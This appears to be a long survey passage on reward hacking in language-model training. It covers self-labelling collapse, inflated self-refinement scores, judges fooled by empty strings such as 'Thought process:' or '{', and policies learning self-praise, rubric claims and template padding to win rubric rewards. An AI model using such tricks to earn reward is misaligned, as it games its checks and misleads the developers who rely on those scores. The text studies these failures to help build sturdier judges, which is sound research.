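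Rewarding a model for confidence instead of agreement doesn't solve this. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for how sure it was of each next word, performance collapsed in every setting they tried. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that a related reward led a model to repeat the same text until it reached the length limit.

Some of the early doubling in accuracy may have come from abilities Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had, which almost any training might have brought out. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier studies in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved models as much as true answers did, and in which methods that worked on Qwen models failed on others. Training the model on the same problems with random rewards would show how much the votes contributed.

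### Labels that stay the same

The simplest remedy is to choose the labels by majority vote before training starts. Shafayat and colleagues had the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer the DAPO problems, stored the majority answer to each, and trained a copy of the model on them. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak reached with labels that changed during training.

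Fixed labels prevent a model from earning full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. If the stored label is 1 for 2% of the problems, a model that always answers 1 earns 2% of the available reward. With changing labels, it would earn all of the reward, because the labels would change to match its answers.

But the labels still come from the same model, so they contain its mistakes. In the example with the 40% wrong answer, the stored label would be that answer, and training would still make the model certain of it. The fixed checkpoint doesn't change during training, but it has the same blind spots the model started with.

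An experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that wrong labels can do less damage if they stay fixed than labels that start out more accurate but change with the model. They took 2,048 questions with known answers and replaced some of those answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. However, Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs.

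Fixed labels also can't improve as the model does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tracked the accuracy of pseudo-labels during training. When a fixed teacher model supplied the labels, their accuracy stayed nearly flat. With ordinary majority voting, it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

### Rephrased questions and a slower teacher

*Co-rewarding* tries to keep the labels improving without letting the model being trained control them. In one version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each phrasing becomes the label for the other. If the trained model makes a mistake that depends on the wording, the two majority answers may differ, in which case the mistake is no longer rewarded.

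A model that answers 0 to every question passes this test, because it gives the same answer to both phrasings. The cross-check may make such a collapse harder to reach, but a collapsed model still gets the full reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that this version stayed stable when they trained on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. They suggest that MATH questions may be easier to rephrase in varied ways.

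The rephrased questions also help without any cross-checking. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K after training on MATH by ordinary majority vote. Adding the rephrased questions to the training set raised this to 93.5%, and also exchanging labels between the phrasings raised it only slightly further, to 93.7%.

The second version uses a teacher that changes slowly. The teacher starts as a copy of the model and votes on the labels. After each step, its weights move a little towards those of the model in training:

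new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

The value of α starts at about 0.99 and rises towards 1. Replacing half of the teacher's weights takes about 69 steps at 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.9999. If the model suddenly starts answering 0 to everything, the teacher's labels change little, and the model loses reward.

The third version combines the two, so the slow teacher votes on both phrasings and the labels are then exchanged. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 contain competition problems, and AIME 2024 is the hardest.

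| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| Current model's majority vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Fixed teacher | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Slow teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Slow teacher and rephrased questions | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |

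The slow teacher beat the fixed one on all four tests and stayed stable on both training sets. Rephrasing alone was hardly better than the ordinary vote. The ordinary vote's scores presumably come from before the collapse, since a model that gave one answer to everything couldn't reach 78.6%. The table therefore understates the practical advantage of a method that doesn't have to be stopped before it collapses.

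Training on true answers still gives clearly better results on the three competition tests. On GSM8K, several self-labelled models beat the model trained on true answers, but the untrained model's score of 27.8% is oddly low. It scored 72.4% on MATH-500, which has harder problems, so its GSM8K score probably reflects trouble with the answer format more than with arithmetic. Part of the gain from training may come from learning to present answers properly, which a model can do without correct labels.

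The slow teacher is independent of the model only in that it lags behind it. It starts from the same model, so it begins with the same mistakes, and it picks up new ones if the model drifts gradually enough. Runs of around 300 steps can't rule out a slow collapse over several thousand, although raising α towards 1 makes a collapse less likely because it almost freezes the teacher by the end.

### Looking at the reasoning, or preparing the model first

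Another approach bases the reward on the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that in correct responses, the intermediate steps usually made the response's own final answer more likely than the answers from other attempts. In incorrect responses, the answer favored by the steps tended to keep changing until late in the reasoning. Their method, CoVo, rewards responses whose steps consistently favor their own final answer and adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning.

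This could catch the sucrose response, whose working pointed to 68.4 grams rather than 0, as long as some other attempt gave 68.4 as its answer. Once all attempts give the same answer, every step counts as consistent under the paper's definition, because there is no other answer to compare. The bonus is meant to prevent this. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that the reward stayed accurate for longer than a majority vote, but the gain in final accuracy was small. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% with CoVo, 51.0% with majority voting and 51.8% with GRPO on true answers.

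Rahman and colleagues changed the model instead of the reward. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B further on about 52 billion tokens (word pieces) of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Majority voting then produced substantial gains, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model gained nothing or got worse. Preparing the model with final solutions without the reasoning didn't work either.

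During preparation, the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so an answer key had already shaped the model before it began to label its own work. This is a reasonable use of a limited supply of checked answers, but it doesn't show that a model can improve using only its own judgement.

### One model as author and judge

A model can also mislead itself even when no training is involved. This can happen in self-refinement, where a model repeatedly rewrites its work based on its own criticism. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date, so the results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is with current models.

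The same model served as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced five successive rewrites of each original essay.

The researchers also varied how much of the conversation each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model.

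For comparison, 23 hired graders with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same criteria. Three of them graded each essay, and none saw two essays from the same series, so they couldn't give an essay credit for improving on the last draft or following earlier advice.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the human graders did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas in which both sets of scores rose steadily. For depth, details and style, the human scores stopped rising after one round or eventually fell.

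GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, especially since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differed in other ways.

### Shared history

GPT-3.5 served as a second, offline judge, with the same criteria but without the earlier conversation. Like the human graders, it saw one essay at a time, and its scores stayed close to theirs. The inflated scores therefore didn't come simply from using a language model as a judge.

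The gap between the judge in the conversation and the human graders was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The length of the history can't explain this, because one role still saw more rounds than either did in the one-round setting, where the gap was clear. With only 23 essays per combination, though, the test could have missed a smaller gap.

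Pan and colleagues think that because the author and judge are the same model, they are vulnerable to the same shortcuts and drift towards essays that both misjudge. The offline judge's scores are hard to reconcile with this. It was also the same model, so it should have overrated the essays too if they had exploited the model's blind spots. A simpler explanation is that the judge became more generous because it could see its own advice and the author's attempts to follow it, which would mean that the conversation misled it more than the essays did.

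The scores rose while quality stalled or fell, which is reward hacking as Wang and colleagues define it. This happened even though the system did not select essays by score, as best-of-n and archive search do. It never compared an essay's score with the previous one and always passed on the latest draft, so the judge could influence the essays only through what it wrote to the author.

The experiment suggests a simple precaution, grading each draft in a new conversation without its history. ACES did something similar when it hid the target skills from the model that described its puzzles. But the offline judge in the essay experiment only scored finished drafts and didn't influence how the author rewrote them. If its scores and advice guided the author for five rounds, its scores might drift away from human opinion too. Pan and colleagues also never paired an author with a different model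 as judge, so their results can't show whether that would work better than removing the history.

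## Answer-checking judges that accept empty answers

Several widely used judges that check a model's final answer against an answer key have accepted a lone colon as correct. Such judges should be harder to exploit than a model that grades its own work, because they only have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, not solve the problem or assess quality.

### Why an answer key still needs a judge

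A program that compares an answer with the key by fixed rules is almost always right when it accepts the answer, but it can reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common programs of this kind on mathematics problems and found that they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected a larger share when the answers came from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

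When a checking program rejects correct answers, training penalises them. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers the program rejected, and the model they were training averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% without the recheck. Such a judge receives the reference answer, the response and usually the question, and replies yes or no. A yes earns a reward of 1 and a no earns 0.

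### Full marks for "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run failed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the model's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they later gave the trained model 5,000 other questions, about 94% of its responses were only "Thought Process:" and the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

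The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten strings, using five sets of questions. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers, such as "Solution" and its equivalents in other languages. None of these strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table's last column gives each judge's accuracy on ordinary answers from a public benchmark.

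| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one set | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts empty ones more than four times as often. It also accepts them far more often than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B does. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves, find that the reference answer is right, and accept the response without properly comparing the two.

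Results from removing the question from the judge's prompt support this explanation. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH problems. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need to see these questions to tell whether two answers are equivalent. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was less reliable. This method lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%.

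Master-RM-7B, the last judge in the table, is the researchers' proposed fix. They kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, which usually announces what the solution will do. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to 160,000 graded examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. Earlier researchers had trained the same model on the 160,000 examples alone, and its average rate was already down to 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from training on ordinary graded examples. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the evidence for this fix is only offline. Nobody had trained a generator against the new judge to see whether the generator would find other flaws in it.

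### How newer judges do

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested the same ten strings on later models. Depending on the problem set, Qwen3-30B accepted at least one of the strings on 79% to 98% of problems, and Llama-3.3-70B did so on 33% to 99%. These figures are naturally higher than the averages in the table because a problem counts if any of the ten strings works.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two judges released that year on 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B's highest acceptance rate was 1.5%, for "Thought process:". Newer judges can therefore be much better, but a generator may need only one remaining flaw to exploit them. The ten strings from 2025 don't include "{", so a developer who tested Qwen3.6-35B only on those could have missed its main weakness.

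### How often a flaw would pay

Knowing a judge's flaws is not enough to predict which ones a generator will exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to check answers more accurately, and after about 450 training steps the generator began exploiting it with "{" and long strings of gibberish. The generator did not exploit the original version of the judge, even though that version accepted empty symbols about 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned one.

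Lyu and colleagues start from the fact that training can reinforce a pattern only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure, which they express as the expected number of rewarded responses per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

Suppose a generator writes 256 responses per step. In 2% of them, it claims that its "advanced algorithms" have shown the answer to be correct, and the judge accepts this 61% of the time. This yields 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewards per step. In another 1%, the generator says that certain theorems prove the answer correct, and the judge accepts this 90% of the time, which yields about 2.3 rewards per step. The generator should exploit the "advanced algorithms" claim first, even though the theorem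 claim fools the judge more often when it is used.

The researchers tested almost exactly this case by putting the two claims into 2% and 1% of a model's fine-tuning examples. In one run, the model then produced them in 2.1% and 0.6% of its responses, which gave exposures of 3.3 and 1.4. It began exploiting the "advanced algorithms" claim at step 60 in that run and at step 50 in a second run.

### Testing the prediction

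The generator in these experiments, a small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever produces the 14 patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses contained one, so exposure would be below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all.

Lyu and colleagues therefore made the patterns more common. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the model, so a pattern could be rare in one and common in another while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same. They measured both rates and recorded the exposures before training.

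The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used eight responses to each of 32 problems, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. Twenty-four runs paired four judges with hard and easy problems, nine tried three more judges on hard problems, and three were controls without added patterns. A separate program checked whether the answers were correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of outputs that showed the pattern and were wrong but accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

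Exploitation occurred in 12 runs and always began with the pattern that had the highest exposure. It began with the pattern that had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and with the pattern that the generator produced most often in only two. No exploitation occurred in the control runs.

The false-positive rate alone is still a useful warning. In a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the first 24 runs, the exploited pattern has the higher false-positive rate about 94% of the time and the higher exposure about 97% of the time. Exposure is most useful when a judge has several serious flaws and a developer wants to know which matters first. It also helps predict when exploitation will start, since doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

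The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they aren't 12 independent tests. Six further runs each had their own starting model. In each, the researchers added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that the one with the higher exposure was lower on one of the two factors that make up exposure. In all six runs, the model first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

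None of the six runs with the judge xVerify led to exploitation. It gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, and it accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. Huang and colleagues also trained a generator against a larger version of xVerify and saw no exploitation. They suggest that text in an answer can more easily mislead a judge that reasons before deciding. Neither experiment shows how xVerify would handle untested patterns.

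### Why hard problems matter

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. There was none on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on them.

The way GRPO compares responses explains much of this. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, each accepted response gets a value of:

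√(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q))

The factor of 7/8 comes from calculating the standard deviation slightly differently than in the earlier examples. If "{" is the only accepted response among the eight, its value is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, its value is about 0.5. The judge's reward for "{" is 1 in both cases, but training reinforces it much more strongly when the honest attempts fail.

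To become more common during training, an exploit also has to be accepted more often than honest attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. A claim that the judge wrongly accepts 61% of the time therefore succeeds far more often than an average attempt at a hard problem. It succeeds no more often than an attempt at an easy problem, so training on easy problems would not make it more common.

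Lyu and colleagues tested a second score that subtracts the acceptance rate of ordinary responses from the false-positive rate. It picked the same first pattern in every run with exploitation, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it scored patterns on easy problems lower. But the hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for this contrast.

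Easier problems also helped prevent collapse in majority-vote training, but a model that already solves nearly all of its training problems has little left to learn from them.

### Blocking one pattern

A developer who finds a flaw could add a rule to reject answers that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one such pattern blocked, and exploitation still occurred in all four.

In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, which wasn't the one the model had exploited first in the original run. The model exploited the same pattern as it had originally. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first. The model exploited a different one instead, and the block delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

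Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the model's ordinary responses. The pattern offered almost no advantage, and the model never exploited it.

Even when an exploit isn't blocked, another can replace it. In one run, the model began exploiting "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, although the exposure of "Thought process:" was only 1.5 before training. The judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Once most responses in a group were "{" instead of failed attempts at the problem, only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could beat the average response. Exposure measured before training can't predict these later changes, so a developer would need to measure it again during the run.

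### Why the more accurate judge did worse

Lyu and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned judge from the puzzling case and its original version. On the generator's ordinary responses, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one.

The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. The three starting models were the same for both judges, so the fine-tuned judge's higher false-positive rates explain its higher exposures.

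An accuracy test would hardly ever reveal this, because the patterns are so rare in the model's ordinary responses that a random sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-ten chance of containing any.

It is less clear that the fine-tuning caused the higher rates. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, and the original's didn't. Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced false positives in their tests by removing the question, so some of the difference may come from the prompt. Running both judges with the same prompt would show whether fine-tuning was the cause.

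*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately built errors into a checker, and concludes that here too the overall error rate doesn't reliably predict how training will go. Gupta and Joshi report that accepting wrong answers that contained the word "python" left the trained model with 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%, while accepting wrong answers that opened with "Certainly" left it with 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start and how much reward it gained by using it, which is close to the idea of exposure.

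### Auditing a judge before training

A developer can measure exposure with fairly little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each starting model and set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generates, and tested each pattern on 471 problems.

An audit has to use the same judge prompt as training. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on at most 12% of problems in any of their three mathematics sets. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question but worded the instructions differently, and the same judge accepted the string on 86% of their problems. The problems differed too, but a gap this large makes it risky to rely on someone else's test of a judge.

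An audit also covers only the patterns someone has listed. All 14 in this study came from earlier work, and a more capable generator might find others. The problems had whole-number answers, so the results may not carry over to judges that apply rubrics, which have other biases.

The main uncertainty is whether exposure predicts exploitation as well when nobody has added the patterns. The control runs can't show this, because no exploitation occurred in them. They also don't show that an ordinary model is safe, because they lasted only 300 steps. By the researchers' formula for timing, an exposure of 0.03 would lead to exploitation after roughly 10,000 steps, though the formula may not hold that far outside the range they tested.

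Exploitation can also start much sooner without any added patterns, as it did in the failed run that first revealed "Thought process:". In *AdvJudge-Zero*, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with Qwen3-30B as its judge, and the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses in five of ten runs on MATH. Most of the false positives across those experiments were completely empty responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong responses in each of three runs. The larger model solved more problems and exploited the judge less, which fits the idea that a model gains most from exploits when its honest attempts fail. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often either model gave empty responses before training, so we can't tell from their runs whether exposure would have predicted the outcome.

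## Training against rubrics applied by a judge

An answer key works only when a question has one correct answer. A patient's question about chest pain can have many good responses, and so can a request for a short story in a particular style. Developers often train models for such tasks with rubrics. The judge decides whether a response meets each of perhaps 10 or 20 criteria, and it can get any of them wrong. The rubric can also be wrong or incomplete.

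### How a rubric becomes a reward

A language model usually writes the rubric before training. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer, and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge's verdicts are combined into one score, such as the 0.65 in the tap example, and GRPO compares the scores across a group of responses.

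Some rubrics give pitfalls a negative weight. Suppose the hardware chain adds a criterion, "tells the reader to take the tap apart with the water on", with a weight of −1.0. The positive weights still total 2.0, so a friendly draft that lists the parts but makes this mistake scores (0.7 + 0.3 − 1.0) ÷ 2.0, or 0.

In medicine, an answer has to be accurate, complete and suitably cautious, and a single rating blends these qualities. In creative writing, the criteria can specify what a particular piece needs. Instruction following suits rubrics because a complicated request breaks down into simple checks, such as whether a response avoids a forbidden word, and these are easier to judge than whether it follows every instruction at once. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, had experts write requests with six or more instructions about matters such as tone, length and structure, with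 up to 20 criteria for each request.

Rubrics seem to help. In the comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, training with rubrics instead of plain ratings gave scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The 7% is better evidence because the science test has known answers.

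### A judge with a known bias

Wang and colleagues chose the judge's bias themselves, so they could see how much of a rising score came from it. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores a response against the rubric, and another checks only whether the response has a chosen feature:

reward = clean score + α × bonus

The clean score runs from 0 to 1, and the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so a poor response with a clean score of 0.4 gets 0.9 if it has the feature, more than a good response that gets 0.8 without it.

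They tried four biases:

- Wording: particular words or phrases, such as "empower" in one dataset and "feel free" in the other.
- Tone: warm or reassuring phrases, such as a kind closing line.
- Self-praise: statements that the response is good or meets the requirements.
- Format: a fixed structure, such as exactly three sections.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model, which was trained with GRPO. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. There was a separate run for each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight runs.

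### When exploitation began

Wang and colleagues defined the onset of exploitation using two measurements. The first is the average gap between the biased and clean scores. Since the bonus is the only difference between them, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earned the bonus. The second is the share of responses with a total reward of at least 0.99 that contain the feature, as detected by text-matching rules.

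They smoothed both measurements over five steps and paired each of three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four for the feature (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, they found the first step at which both measurements reached their thresholds. They defined the onset as the step that came up most often.

Under this definition, the clean score can still be rising at the onset, so the onset marks when the shortcut spread and not necessarily when quality began to decline. The table shows the six runs with exploitation. The test score comes from HealthBench for the health runs and, for the others, from IFBench, which uses instructions that a program can check.

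| Run | Onset (range over the 12 pairs) | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, wording | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, wording | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |

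The two runs without exploitation were the tone run on VerInstruct and the format run on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare in the model's ordinary answers, which would fit the idea of exposure.

### Why some biases are found sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers. It compares good responses (clean scores above 0.5) with poor ones (below 0.5), all from the first 60 steps. For example, if 10% of the good responses and 18% of the poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are about 0.11 and 0.22, and the ratio is about 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

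In both datasets, features with a higher ratio were exploited sooner. If the ratio were unrelated to when exploitation began, there would be a 1 in 36 chance of seeing this order in both sets of three runs. The pattern is also plausible because training reinforces good answers from the start, so features that usually accompany them spread too. A feature that appears mostly in poor answers has a smaller net advantage because those answers have lower clean scores. If self-praising responses score 0.2 lower on average, a bonus of 0.5 gives them a net advantage of only 0.3.

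The wording bias also appeared earlier when the bonus was larger. On HealthBench, it began at step 133 with α at 0.3, step 91 with α at 0.5, and step 70 with α at 1.0.

After the onset, most shortcuts spread quickly. The wording shortcut on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of responses in under 30 steps at every bonus size. The format shortcut on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up. Its spread was limited because the format was harder for the model to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the wording every time but the format only 66% of the time.

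### What exploitation cost

Training without any added bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the wording or tone bias, the model kept only a small part of this gain, and with self-praise its score fell to 36.1. On IFBench, training without a bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while all three exploited runs finished below 31.7. Self-praise did the most damage, although it was the last bias to be exploited in each dataset.

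This could easily have gone unnoticed in a broader test. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to general questions, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share some of the preferences that the models had learned to satisfy.

The "clean" judge is also a language model, with biases nobody has measured. Both scores contain its errors, so these cancel out of the gap between the scores, but they could still distort the finding that quality stalled or fell. Two of the researchers checked the judge by grading responses from 24 randomly chosen steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, which is reasonably close, but an average of absolute differences can't show whether the judge was too generous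 or became more so during training. The IFBench results don't have this problem, because a program can check those instructions.

### Finding the onset from the training log

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find when the shortcut starts to spread, using a log of the run. The log contained the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores at each step, but not the clean scores or the name of the bias. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, and measures how common it is at different steps to narrow down the onset.

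The better of two versions missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Most of this error came from the VerInstruct format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, which is still within the range in the table. In the other five runs, it was off by 4 to 16 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

The agent was less reliable at identifying the cause. In the HealthBench tone run, it was only seven steps late, but it described the shortcut as padding with commentary when it was actually warm phrasing. A developer who relied on that description to fix the judge might fix the wrong thing.

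The evaluation also covered only the six runs with exploitation, so we don't know how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Testing it on the two unexploited runs would have been an obvious place to start. The agent worked on finished logs, in which it could see how the shortcut turned out by the end of the run, and spotting the same shortcut at step 70 of a live run would be harder.

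### Self-praise that nobody planted

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that self-praise became widespread even without a planted bias, which might be easier to exploit than the biases judges really have. They first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that had been shown the rubrics, then used reinforcement learning on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own quality.

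One response about a problem in statistical physics included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long, contained the full derivation and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. When the researchers told the same judge not to credit such claims and had it regrade the flagged responses, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The habit may have started in the imitation stage. The larger model could see the rubric when it wrote its answers, so some of the rubric's language may have ended up in them, much as the target skills ended up in the puzzle descriptions in ACES. The drop to 0.404 may overstate the problem, because the new instruction could have made the judge stricter in general. A second model's average barely changed, but only 1.7% of its responses were flagged and regraded, which is too few to tell whether the judge became stricter.

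### The same rubric with stronger judges

When the judge has no planted bias, researchers need another way to tell real gains from the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded the same responses with the same rubrics and instructions, so any disagreement had to come from the judges.

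The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated:

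exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the judge credits ten equally weighted criteria that it didn't credit 25 steps earlier, and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak judge, so the policy's small size didn't cause it.

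The rate could rise even if the policy weren't exploiting the judge more, because real improvements become scarcer as training goes on and mistakes then make up a larger share of what the judge newly credits. But other measurements also suggest that exploitation increased. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, graded by a model outside the panel, that policy peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by the same step.

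*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found a similar split with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, and GPT-4o-mini again as the training judge. On hard HealthBench questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Late in training, many responses consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in the rubrics for many questions, so a single template can earn credit on all of them.

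### How the judges were fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the response was about the right topic but didn't make the specific point.

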